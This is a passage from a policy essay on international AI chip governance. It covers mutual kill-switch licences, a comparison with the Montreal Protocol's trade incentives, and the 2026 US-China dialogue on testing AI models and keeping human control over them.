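Some states might accept a shut-off switch if every side had one. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing through expiring licences. A country falling behind in AI could use that threat to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. This would address the Chinese objection, which is to a switch that only Washington controls. But the United States would have to give China power over chips in Texas, and Congress seems very unlikely to approve that.

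### Could market access draw states in?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a trade rule that rewarded joining. From 1990, members had to stop importing the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and banned imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that hadn't joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied anyway.

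By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, because they took away the advantage of staying out. Scholars often cite South Korea as an example, since it exported refrigerators and cars and joined in 1992.

A deployment rule could work like the treaty and admit any product that met the standard, whoever made it. The treaty could take effect only once its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, and American companies already own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If the United States joined, chipmakers and cloud companies elsewhere would risk losing a large market.

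The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is imperfect. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, so complying was fairly cheap, but a state that wants to train AI models unobserved has no substitute for unmonitored chips. Switching refrigerants also didn't let foreign governments locate the refrigerators, as governance features could do with chips. And the treaty's members decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. AI models trained on chips without the features are like those goods, and can cross borders just as easily.

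The last difference is the most serious for China. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. A deployment rule would need a comparable reward, and the obvious one is better chips. Congress is moving in the other direction. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders have also cleared for the defense bill, aims to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. China has little reason to accept foreign checks for access to a market that would stay closed to it. It might consider them in exchange for Blackwells, but Washington would then have to decide that allowing verified chips into China was safer than allowing none, which many in Congress would dispute.

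Trade pressure should work better on states, most obviously Malaysia, that import their accelerators and want to sell computing time to Americans and Europeans.

### What are the United States and China discussing?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

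Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its agenda on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The agenda he described didn't include chip verification or limits on computing power.

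Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account of the meeting didn't mention AI chips (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

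The item on testing models could still lead to a modest use of jointly trusted hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, while secure chips are scarce, states could use them only to run tests on finished models. Each government could then trust the other's results without seeing the model. This would take far fewer chips than monitoring whole data centers, and engineers from both countries could try out a shared design before either government had to decide whether to require it.
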